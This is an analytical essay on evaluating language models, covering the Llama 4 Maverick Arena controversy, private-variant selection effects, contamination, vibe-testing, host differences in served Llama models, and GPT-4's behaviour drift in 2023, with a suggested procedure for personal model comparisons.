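On 8 April Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of the battles. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customization clearer. The battles showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). With the style adjustment on, the experimental model dropped from second place to fifth. A journalist who read the battles for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was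 baffled that users kept preferring answers that were often wrong and too wordy, though this is an impression and not a count of errors.

Arena then tested the model that Meta had released, and by 12 April it was in 32nd place. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* reports that it ranked behind GPT-4o, which the experimental version had beaten.

A fall of 30 places may overstate the difference for users, because many models had nearly the same score. The Decoder notes that an older Qwen model ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the rank of 2 belonged to a model that nobody could download, and it was a poor guide to how the released model performed on harder work. The released Maverick only tied with a year-old GPT-4o on Aider's coding exercises.

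Because Arena limits prompt length, its rankings also didn't reflect a weakness in understanding long texts. On Fiction.live's test of long-story comprehension, Maverick scored 28.1% at 120,000 tokens and the smaller Scout scored 15.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Maverick did no better than Llama 3.3 70B.

### Private variants and shares of the data

Meta had tested many other versions before the launch. Arena allowed companies to test unreleased models under code names and did not publish the scores of models that were never released. Singh and colleagues sampled Arena's battles from January to March 2025 and found 27 unreleased models that appeared to be Meta's, all in March. Another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for image tasks brought the total to 43. Google had ten on the main site. These counts are approximate because the researchers identified the models by asking each one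 who had made it.

Singh's team also examined how Arena's prompts and votes are divided among companies, which can use them to improve their models. Across 2 million battles, the team estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while all 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. One reason was that Arena showed some companies' models far more often. On its busiest day, a model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 17.9% for Meta, despite Llama's open weights, and 3.3% for a small company called Reka.

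To estimate how much the data helps, the team trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. It then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on the MMLU exam |
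|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score dipped slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to Arena. The gains themselves are well supported, at least for prompts like Arena's and a judge like GPT-4o. The exam score is weaker evidence that they were limited to Arena, because a model can become much better at writing helpful answers without getting better at multiple choice. A different set of open-ended prompts would have been a fairer comparison.

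Arena had also nearly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models in battles, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affects the ratings because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that conditions stay the same, but the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model removed early keeps a rating based on the earlier mix of prompts. When Singh's team simulated four models and retired one halfway through a shift in tasks, the ranking changed completely.

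### Choosing the best of many scores

A company that tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best score gains partly through luck. Suppose it submits identical copies of one model, and each gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. By chance alone, each rating will typically be about 6 points too high or too low. The highest rating will be too high by about 10 points on average with ten copies, 13 with 27 and 14 with 50. More votes per copy would reduce this inflation.

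Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the live Arena site. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, so Arena is right that the difference was noise. But a company benefits from that noise if it can discard the lower score.

The other gain comes from real differences between variants of a model. They answer in different styles, and the one that scores highest on Arena probably suits Arena's voters best. Two variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. If the company releases the winning variant, its rating is mostly deserved, but only for the kinds of prompts and voters that Arena has. With Maverick, however, Meta published the rating of one variant and released another.

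The researchers' simulation doesn't settle the size of the combined effect. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in Arena's defense, objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had assumed. Arena ran its own simulation with real votes and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the rough figure of 14 above. That seems a fair estimate of the gain from luck, but it leaves out the gain from tailoring a model to the voters, which Arena considers legitimate.

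### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena rejected most of the paper in its reply. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site could handle. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses a model as the judge rather than human votes, so the training experiment had not measured performance on Arena itself. It argued that new votes after a model's release soon remove any inflation due to luck. According to The Decoder, the organizers also defended the practice, saying that helping models suit millions of people's preferences was "a positive thing".

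One dispute was mostly about what counts as an open model. Arena objected that open models had 40.9% of the battles, not 8.8%. The researchers' figure of roughly 9% covered only fully open models, whose code and data are public as well as their weights. Adding the researchers' 29.7% for open-weight models such as Llama gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

Both sides had something to gain. Many of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The project began when they noticed that Arena was showing one of their models less often than closed ones. The paper discloses this, and its other contributors came from universities and a nonprofit institute. Arena depends on companies submitting models, and its annualized revenue was $100 million by June 2026.

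Arena has since changed several rules. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records a new weighting in July 2025 that stops frequently shown models from dominating the calculation. The new weighting widened the margins of error and produced more ties. Since September 2025, models that Arena tested before their release have carried a "preliminary" label until enough new votes come in.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since 30 April 2026, addresses the Maverick problem more directly. A company that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models. But companies may still test multiple private variants, withdraw them and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues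 had asked Arena to publish every score and cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time.

New biases keep appearing in the votes. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats. Users in those chats favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a correction for each bias.

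Arena has also started to rank agents by what happens while they work, since a vote on a finished answer doesn't capture much of that. These measures can have their own flaws. One scored how well an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. In September 2026, Arena changed that measure to count getting things right the first time.

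### Contamination in fixed tests

Arena receives new prompts every day, while a fixed benchmark uses the same questions for years, so its questions have more time to leak into training data. This contamination may let a model reproduce an answer it could not have worked out.

If a model would get a share p of the questions right without memorizing any, and it has memorized a random share c of them, its score becomes p + c(1 − p). A model that would otherwise score 80% and has memorized a tenth of the test will score 82%. The increase is only two percentage points because the model would have gotten most of the memorized questions right anyway.

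Overlap can change the apparent error rate by a larger percentage than it changes the score. Llama 3.1 405B missed 3.2 of every hundred problems on GSM8K. Without the 1.3 points that Meta attributed to overlap, it would have missed 4.5, about 40% more.

Contamination distorts a comparison between model families when more of the test appears in one model's training data than in the other's. Outsiders can't easily check this for GPT-4 or Llama without the training text. Even a developer's own search for matching phrases can miss translated or reworded questions.

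Writing new questions avoids the problem of memorized answers, provided both models answer both the old and new sets. If both lose five points on the new questions, those questions may just be harder. If one model loses one point and the other loses eight, the second probably got part of its old score from memorized answers. The Harvard diagnosis study tested new cases on Llama 3.1 405B but not on GPT-4.

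Arena's prompts often repeat. Singh and colleagues found that about a fifth of the prompts they received between November 2024 and April 2025 were duplicates or near-duplicates, and that 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January. A company that has one month's prompts therefore already has some of the prompts its models will be tested on the next month.

Changes in grading can also change scores on a fixed leaderboard, even when the model stays the same. A few days after Llama 4's release, Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers worded as "The best answer is A". Scout's overall score rose from 36 to 43, while Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50.

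### When a higher rank is not a better model

Adjacent entries on a leaderboard often have scores too close to rank reliably, and sampling error is only part of the reason. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, on which agents fix 500 real problems from 12 software projects. The top ten entries form 45 pairs, and Huang counted a lead within a pair as established only if chance could not easily explain it and it was at least two percentage points, with each project given equal weight.

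By that rule, 39 of the 45 pairs had no clear winner, five had one, and one depended on how much weight each project got. Under a stricter calculation that allows for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner. The equal weighting matters because the projects contribute very different numbers of problems. One entry that solved 78.8% of the problems came out ahead of two that solved 79.2%.

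Larger gaps are easier to establish. Huang also looked at AgentRewardBench, a collection of agents' attempts at web tasks that experts marked as successes or failures. GPT-4o succeeded in 32.8% of its attempts and Llama 3.3 in 18.1%. Llama had no attempts on one of the four groups of tasks, so a fairer comparison weights the other three equally. GPT-4o still led on those, 27.6% to 15.4%, and the 95% intervals did not overlap.

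The experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead of GPT-4o, but GPT-4o came first when GPT-4o mini judged the same attempts. GPT-4o mini was also more lenient, giving the agents an overall success rate 7.9 points higher than the experts did. Kim's team had found that model judges tend to overrate models from their own company. That could explain GPT-4o's first place, but a comparison of four agents is too small to show that it does.

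## Informal testing with one's own questions

Leaderboards average over other people's prompts, so many users also try a new model on a few of their own, a habit known as vibe-testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, mostly AI experts and other technical people, and 82% said they had done it. About three quarters used tasks from their own work, and two thirds compared different models' answers. But half made up their prompts as they went, only 10% kept a consistent set, and 39% ran the same prompt more than once.

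Of those who answered the question, 86% had come across a model that felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. The researchers recruited people through social media for a study of vibe-testing, so the survey probably overstates how common the practice is.

### Three informal tests

*Llama 3.1 405B vs GPT-4o* (2024), an online article, compares Llama with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on eight prompts. The author read and judged the answers. Two of the prompts asked for JSON, a structured text format that software can read.

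| Prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Say which is larger, 9.11 or 9.9 | GPT-4o right, Llama wrong |
| Combine two functions and find a value | Both right |
| Write a Tetris game in Python | GPT-4o's game worked, Llama's was unplayable |
| Call a tool to calculate two factorials | Both right, Llama slightly more precise |
| Calculate the factorials, then pass them to a second tool | Both wrong |
| Extract a company's details as JSON | Equally good |
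| Extract medical terms and relationships as JSON | GPT-4o better |
| Describe a sunrise in the Alps | GPT-4o better |

GPT-4o was clearly ahead on four prompts and Llama on none. If the two models were equally good, one or the other would win all four one time in eight. The eight prompts are weak support for the article's recommendation of GPT-4o for most practical uses, which it based partly on GPT-4o being a more finished product. The prompt that both models failed was also a poor test of tool use. It told them to list all their tool calls at once, but the second call needed the results of the first, so a model could pass only by working out the factorials itself.

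*My benchmark for large language models* (Nicholas Carlini, 2024) takes a more systematic approach, with nearly 100 tests based on past conversations with language models. Most of the tests run the code a model writes and check the result automatically. In one, the model has to write a program that draws an American flag. The software runs the program, prompts a second model to identify the flag in the image, and checks the reply for "United States" or "USA".

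GPT-4 did fairly well at exploring and updating an unfamiliar database, which most models could not do at all. No model recognized a file in uuencode, an old way of sending files as text, and very few could explain a short but confusing line of C code. The models did very badly at writing programs in a language that Carlini had just invented.

Automatic checks can contain mistakes too. One of Carlini's sample tests asks for a "hello world" program and searches the output for "hello world". As printed, that check would fail a program that wrote the more common "Hello, World!", because of the comma.

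*LLMFAO*, a community test by dustalov, compared 59 models on 13 prompts. Its 124 paid annotators, with five judging each pair of answers, ranked GPT-4 first and the chat version of Llama 2 70B fifth. When GPT-4 was the judge, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo came first, GPT-4 sixth and Llama 2 70B eighth. The human annotators also ranked Llama 2 7B seven places above Llama 2 13B. That may be an accident of the 13 prompts, so the order in the middle of the table deserves little trust.

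### What a personal test can catch

Carlini complains that existing benchmark questions resemble homework. Carlini mostly asks models to start a programming project, change existing code, or answer a question that is hard to put into search keywords. Carlini's own tests also use plain wording, since most users just type a question, while benchmark developers often work hard to find the prompt that gets the best answer.

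A private question is unlikely to be in a model's training data, but many "personal" questions are not private. The question about 9.11 and 9.9 was already popular when the August 2024 comparison used it, and Tetris is a common programming exercise. Carlini published the tests, so later models may have trained on them. Carlini doesn't care whether a model memorized an answer as long as it is right. That makes sense for a question someone will ask again, but not for one used to judge how well a model does a whole kind of work.

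Informal testers also notice failures that a standard scoring rule may miss. Llama's Tetris game ran without crashing, but the blocks fell too fast and the player could not move or rotate them. When Itzhak and colleagues asked what benchmarks fail to measure well, 61% of respondents chose fit with their own way of working, 41% chose style or tone, and 32% chose consistency.

Style can matter even when both answers are correct. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compared answers to competition math problems that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had both solved. Two language models acting as judges preferred GPT-4o's answer 76% of the time, though this figure may be too high because GPT-4o was one of the judges. Llama tended to over-explain, with a heading for every step of a simple sum. A benchmark that checked only the final answer would not have shown this difference, though a student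 reading the working might well have noticed it.

### How informal judgment goes wrong

Most personal tests have too few questions to detect anything but a large gap, as the earlier sample-size arithmetic showed. Trying each question only once makes the results depend even more on luck. If GPT-4o and Llama each wrote a playable Tetris game in seven tries out of ten, GPT-4o would still succeed and Llama fail 21% of the time when each had a single try.

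Choosing questions by one model's past results also biases a comparison, as in Sandmann's medical study. Suppose a GPT-4 user saves 20 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and a new model later gets ten of them right. If GPT-4 had a 50% chance on each question, it would also get about ten right on a second try.

Running both models again removes that part of the bias, but some remains if the list includes questions that GPT-4 always gets wrong, because the user chose the list for GPT-4's weaknesses and not the new model's. A fair list also has to include tasks that went well.

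Knowing which model wrote an answer can affect how good it seems, and hiding the names may not be enough to prevent this. Dunlap and colleagues used ten traits, such as humor, formatting and comments on ethics, to tell Llama 3 70B's answers from those of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and their program picked the right model 80% of the time. On math problems, five traits were enough to tell GPT-4o from Llama 3.1 405B 97% of the time. Someone who uses both models every day may recognize their answers just as easily.

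People also react more strongly to errors than to successes. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these responses and trained a program to predict when people would change their minds. Its average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

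That difference is not necessarily a bias, because when a model is usually right, a mistake is more informative than another success. But a person who keeps no record can easily let one bizarre mistake outweigh fifty routine successes.

A right answer can also lead people to expect too much of a model. Llama 2 70B correctly tracked how soccer players swapped positions in one puzzle, then failed a nearly identical puzzle that people had expected it to solve. Vafa and colleagues also scored how well people's expectations matched what each of eight models could do. GPT-4 scored highest when the questions a model got right and wrong had equal weight, but lowest when the wrong ones counted 99 times as much. With the heavier weighting, all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 was more likely than Llama to give people false confidence.

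*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of blind votes on Arena, argues that users have become more demanding, so an unchanged model can seem to get worse. Someone who compares a new model with their memory of an old one may be judging them by different standards.

### Why a leaderboard and a personal test can disagree

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users and compared each with the overall ranking. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the average correlation was 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry method and 0.43 with Elo ratings. The paper concludes that overall rankings do not reflect most people's preferences.

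Some of that disagreement is probably noise. One person's votes cover few of the possible pairs of models, so even a user with perfectly average taste would produce an imprecise ranking. The large difference between the two methods also suggests that there were too few votes to determine each person's ranking reliably.

LMSYS found a near tie between Llama 3 70B and the final version of GPT-4 Turbo, with Llama winning 47.7% of the votes that had a winner. Suppose a bookkeeper gave both models 20 calculations from work and preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answer 14 times. Both results could be right, because the bookkeeper's test included only calculations, one of Llama's weak areas on Arena, and none of the creative requests that had raised Llama's average.

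The result could also be luck. Someone whose tasks and tastes matched those of the average Arena voter would still have about a one in twelve chance of seeing GPT-4 Turbo win at least 14 of 20 comparisons. The bookkeeper can check by trying 20 new calculations. If the first result was luck, GPT-4 Turbo should win about ten or eleven of them, but if the difference is real, it should again win around 14. Luck alone would produce 14 or more wins in both rounds less than 1% of the time.

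The bookkeeper can test this explanation by asking both models for help with a speech. If Llama's weakness is in calculation, it should do about as well as GPT-4 Turbo on that task, or better. If the bookkeeper still prefers GPT-4 Turbo, they may simply dislike Llama's style.

A personal test can't reliably detect small differences from a leaderboard result. If GPT-4 Turbo's true win rate on the bookkeeper's tasks were 60%, the bookkeeper would need more than 300 tasks to distinguish it reliably from the leaderboard's 52%. But a difference that takes 300 tasks to detect may not matter much to the bookkeeper.

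Itzhak and colleagues tested whether the user's needs, and not just a change in wording, can change a preference. They had a language model rewrite 100 short Python problems for four imaginary programmers. One problem is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in a single bit. In the rewritten versions, the beginner wants an explanation before each block of code, while the advanced developer wants the finished code and a very brief note. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user.

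Language models then compared GPT-5.1's answers with GPT-4o's from each programmer's point of view. If only one answer was correct, it won automatically. These are GPT-5.1's win rates:

| Imaginary user | Original prompts | Neutral rewording | Personal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| Intermediate learner | 16% | 19% | 77% |
| AI researcher | 63% | 70% | 97% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

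Neutral rewording never changed the win rate by more than seven points, but personal prompts raised it by 85 points for the beginner. The researchers noticed that GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers that went straight to the solution. That may explain why GPT-4o suited a beginner who pasted in the bare problem, while GPT-5.1 suited one who asked for explanations. A ranking based on bare problems would be accurate only for the first beginner.

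The change from 9% to 94% may be exaggerated, because GPT-5.1 was one of the judges and the small human check on personal prompts was inconclusive. On the original prompts, the beginner and the advanced developer had opposite preferences on the same problems. This difference is better supported, because human judges agreed with the language models 89% of the time in a check of 24 comparisons.

### A test procedure

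Itzhak and colleagues provide a nine-stage checklist for testing models on behalf of a group of users. One person choosing between a current model and a new one can use a shorter procedure:

1. Write down a decision rule before running anything. For example, switch only if the new model wins at least 15 of the first 20 tasks that have a winner and its errors cost less in total. Two equally good models would produce a split of 15 to 5 or wider only about 4% of the time.
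2. Save real tasks in the order they come up, including routine ones, until there are about 30. Note what a good answer to each must contain.
3. Give both models the same prompts on the same day, starting a new conversation each time. Run every prompt three times and record the exact model versions and settings.
4. Have a colleague or a script remove the models' names and shuffle the answers. If layout doesn't matter for the job, convert everything to plain text so that the formatting does not reveal the model.
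5. Check whether each answer is correct before deciding which one reads better. Run the code, open the cited source or redo the sum. If a language model does the judging, show it each pair in both orders and record a tie if its verdict changes, as Dunlap and colleagues did.
6. Give every kind of error a cost in minutes. The model with the lower total cost over its three runs wins the task, and equal costs are a tie.
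7. Apply the rule as written. If there are too few tasks with a winner, collect new ones instead of relaxing the rule.

Some of this testing can happen during ordinary work. Monperrus's *commit message llm ranking* describes a script that runs each time the programmer saves a code change. It shows two model-written descriptions of the change, and the programmer picks the better one. The ranking is based on 211 choices among 37 models, so each model appeared only about 11 times on average. The same number of choices between two models would give a much firmer result.

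Weighting errors by cost can reverse a simple count. Here is an invented result for 30 tasks with three runs each:

| Error | Cost of each | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake discovered only later | 30 minutes | 4 | 2 |
| Obvious mistake | 5 minutes | 6 | 12 |
| Wrong format | 1 minute | 5 | 10 |
| All errors | | 15 | 24 |
| Total cost | | 155 minutes | 130 minutes |

The new model makes more errors but takes 25 minutes less in total. One more mistake discovered late would raise its total to 160 minutes and reverse the result, so the rule in step 1 also requires the new model to win most of the tasks that aren't tied.

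Saving a set of tasks makes it easier to compare the next model. In a blog post, ezyang (2025) recommends spending a few dollars to run a personal coding benchmark whenever a new model comes out, then using the results to decide whether to switch. Users should keep the tasks private and replace some of them as their work changes.

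## The models as served and the models people choose

A personal test measures a model as one service ran it on one day. A model with the same name may give different answers a month later or on another company's computers. Some of the difference between a published score and a user's experience is therefore unrelated to how OpenAI or Meta trained the model.

### Llama on other companies' computers

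Few people can run a large Llama model themselves. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, far more than one graphics card can hold, so most of its users pay a company to host it. Hosts compete on price and speed, which gives them a reason to compress the model. The usual method, quantization, stores each parameter less precisely. At 8 bits the model needs about 405 gigabytes, but the rounding can change its answers.

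A host can also change a model's answers without altering any parameters. A chat model needs messages in a particular layout, called a prompt template, and may give rambling answers or fail to follow instructions if the host uses the wrong one. Some hosts also limit how much text they accept, so a model that could process a whole contract may receive only part of it. Meta blamed Llama 4's uneven quality at launch on services that had not set it up properly, a plausible explanation.

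Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to check whether a host is running the model it advertises. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy of Meta's weights, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. A program then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same character. It calculates

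D = R + H − 2B

where R is the average match between two reference answers, H is the average between two of the host's answers, and B is the average between one of each. If the host runs the same model, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. To see how large D can get by chance, the program also calculates it when both sets of answers come from the reference copy.

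In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 services from nine companies, covering the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Eleven of the services (35%) differed from Meta's weights:

| Host | Llama services tested | Services that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Azure AI Studio | 4 | 0 |
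| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together.ai | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

The researchers accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the weights as genuine, so ordinary 16-bit hosting would not have caused a failure. Only two hosts disclosed changes that could affect answers. Fireworks reused stored answers to similar requests, and Together used quantization. Together still passed every test, so either the test did not detect the quantization or Together had not quantized those models. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together. The team told none of the hosts about the work before publishing it.

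A pass is only moderately reassuring, because in trial runs the test missed a swap between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 a quarter of the time. A service that fails does not necessarily give worse answers. When asked three times to continue a passage about a book, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B named the same publisher and year every time, while the reference copy named two different publishers and years. Some users might prefer the more consistent service. On programming problems, services whose answers differed more in wording also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate.

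These differences affect comparisons between model families. For example, Carandang's team tested Llama's consistency through Amazon, though nobody has shown that Amazon's versions still differed from Meta's at the time.

A user's requests may even go to several hosts without the user knowing. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. By default, OpenRouter spreads requests for the same open model across hosts according to price. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 had 16 hosts on OpenRouter, so two tries at the same question could go to copies with different settings.

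### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

A closed model has few hosts, but its owner can replace it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4:

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passed its tests exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
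| The same code with extra text removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia lookups | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Share of opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The two rows on code describe the same answers. The June version had started to surround its code with marks that make it display neatly in a chat window, and the website that ran the tests rejected code with those marks. A person copying code out of ChatGPT would have noticed an improvement, but a program that ran each reply directly would have stopped working. The prompt had asked for code only, so the model still failed to follow instructions when it added the marks.

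An early version of the paper reported only the fall from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that this penalized formatting and gave no evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. They also noticed that the original prime test used only prime numbers. When they tried 500 non-prime numbers, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", so neither could do the task.

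Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, and the drop remained. The two results are compatible because the teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, while Chen's team drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or 5. A model that called numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test, as GPT-4 did in March.

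Another task is better evidence that the March version was working out some of its answers. A number is "happy" if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. In March, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step when counting happy numbers raised its accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6%. In June, GPT-4 skipped the steps and gave just an answer, and the same instruction raised its accuracy only from 32.0% to 35.2%. Without the instruction, the June version was slightly more accurate than the March version. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that GPT-4's behavior had changed but its underlying capability had not.

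On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the March version scores 126.0 and the June version 121.8, with overlapping margins of error. The difference is weak evidence of a general decline.

An average can also hide changes that a regular user would notice. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If none of them went from one wrong option to another, about 8% of answers went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Some of this may be randomness, since GPT-3.5's answers on the opinion survey differed on 2.8% to 7.0% of questions when the researchers ran the same version twice.

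Chen's team measured how much ChatGPT's models changed between dated versions, so a developer who stayed with the March version would have seen none of these changes until OpenAI withdrew it. *ChatLog* (2023) instead asked the live ChatGPT service the same questions every day or every month, which shows when changes reached users. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found on common benchmarks were below 5%.

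Unannounced model changes are hard to plan around even when the average score does not fall. A developer interviewed in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described coming to trust one kind of behavior, which then changed and broke the application built on it. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker and thought people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, but still complained that OpenAI published no proper release notes.

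The problem continued after GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and others tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed.

### Search, tools and speed

A chatbot is a product built around a model. The company adds a system prompt (standing instructions that users don't normally see) and may also add web search, a calculator or memory of earlier conversations. Two products that use the same model can give different answers because only one looked something up. GPT-4o still made false claims with browsing turned on, so search doesn't remove all errors.

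Benchmarks sometimes measure the product as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that a leading index scored Anthropic's Fable 5 and another closed model as deployed systems with fallbacks, in which a different model may handle some requests. Such scores are closer to what a customer gets, but they don't strictly compare single models.

Users easily notice speed, but most accuracy benchmarks don't measure it. *Much Ado About LLaMA* (Faibish, 2026), an article in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, compared LLaMA with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Gemini on 25 workloads, including translating into French, designing a supply chain and explaining how to recall an email. Faibish timed each answer with a stopwatch, from sending the prompt to the appearance of the last word, and averaged three runs at different times of day.

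ChatGPT-4o was 2.45 times as fast as LLaMA on average, according to the article's table, although the text also gives 2.2. It ranged from 6.5 times as fast on the translation to barely faster on a question about AI in the food industry. But seven of the table's 25 rows are named after benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, and according to the article, it includes results published by Meta, so those rows may compare test scores instead of times. Without them, ChatGPT-4o would be about 2.9 times as fast on average.

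The stopwatch times cover the whole wait, including network delays, queues, any web search and the time it takes to display the text, so they can't show which of these caused the difference. Longer answers also take longer to finish, and the article doesn't report the length of the answers or whether they were correct. Faibish credits ChatGPT-4o's lead partly to streaming, which shows words as the model produces them. But streaming mainly affects how soon the first words appear, and the timing ran until the last word appeared.

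The article doesn't name the LLaMA version or the host either. Hosts of open models compete on speed, so a different host might have produced quite different response times. The result fairly describes how long one person waited when using particular products, but it is weak evidence about the models.

For work that needs checking, the time to a correct answer matters more than the time to any answer. If each try takes t seconds, checking takes c seconds, and a fresh try is right with probability p, the average time to a correct answer is (t + c)/p. Suppose one model answers in 10 seconds and is right 80% of the time, and another takes 25 seconds and is right 95% of the time. If checking takes a minute, they average about 88 and 89 seconds per correct answer. If checking takes five minutes, the slower model saves about 45 seconds per correct answer.

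### Why people paid more for closed models

In 2025, people on OpenRouter used open models much less than benchmarks and price would suggest. Nagle and Yue studied the platform's traffic from May to September of that year, which was about 1% of the market for API access to models. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and took 96% of the revenue, although they cost six to eight times as much per token, depending on how the average is calculated.

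Open models averaged about 90% of closed models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. In the first half of 2024, an open model took 27 weeks on average to match the best closed score, compared with 13 weeks a year later.

GPT-4.1 got far more use than Alibaba's open Qwen 235B, even though Qwen scored higher on GPQA (75% against 67%) and a coding test (52% against 46%) at less than a tenth of the price. Among all models with similar prices and scores, open ones got roughly 63% to 88% less use than closed ones. Nagle and Yue estimate that the industry could save about $25 billion a year by switching wherever an open model was cheaper and better on benchmarks. They scaled up this rough figure from a small part of the market, and it leaves out the cost of switching.

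The researchers list several possible explanations but cannot separate them with their data. Convenience is a weak explanation for OpenRouter, because its users reach open and closed models in the same way and the hosts do the technical work. It may matter more elsewhere. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. They named computing costs (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%) as difficulties more often than poor model performance (17%). Mozilla promotes open-source software, so it has some interest in blaming tools rather than models, but the survey is consistent with the idea that the difficulty of running a model is separate from its quality.

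Switching models can require a lot of work even when the change itself takes one line of code. In Chen's Wikipedia test, the software around GPT-4 used the same prompts in March and June, yet the success rate rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version did not use the format the software required. A company that has spent months adjusting its prompts to one model could see a similarly large drop after moving to a better one.

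Trust affects which models people choose, for both sound and unsound reasons. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that Nagle accepts some customers' worries about reliability, regulation and security, but considers it a misconception that using an open model makes a company's private data public. A well-known supplier may also give customers someone to hold responsible when things go wrong, which a small host may not.

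A gain in reliability too small for a benchmark to detect could still justify a closed model's higher price. In the summer of 2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million input tokens and open ones $0.23. On a request of 2,000 tokens, the difference is about a third of a cent. If an error takes five minutes to fix and the employee's time costs $30 an hour, each error costs $2.50. The closed model would then pay for itself if it made one fewer error in about 770 requests. Replies cost more than input, but even if the price difference were ten times as large, the closed model would need to make only one fewer error in 77 requests.

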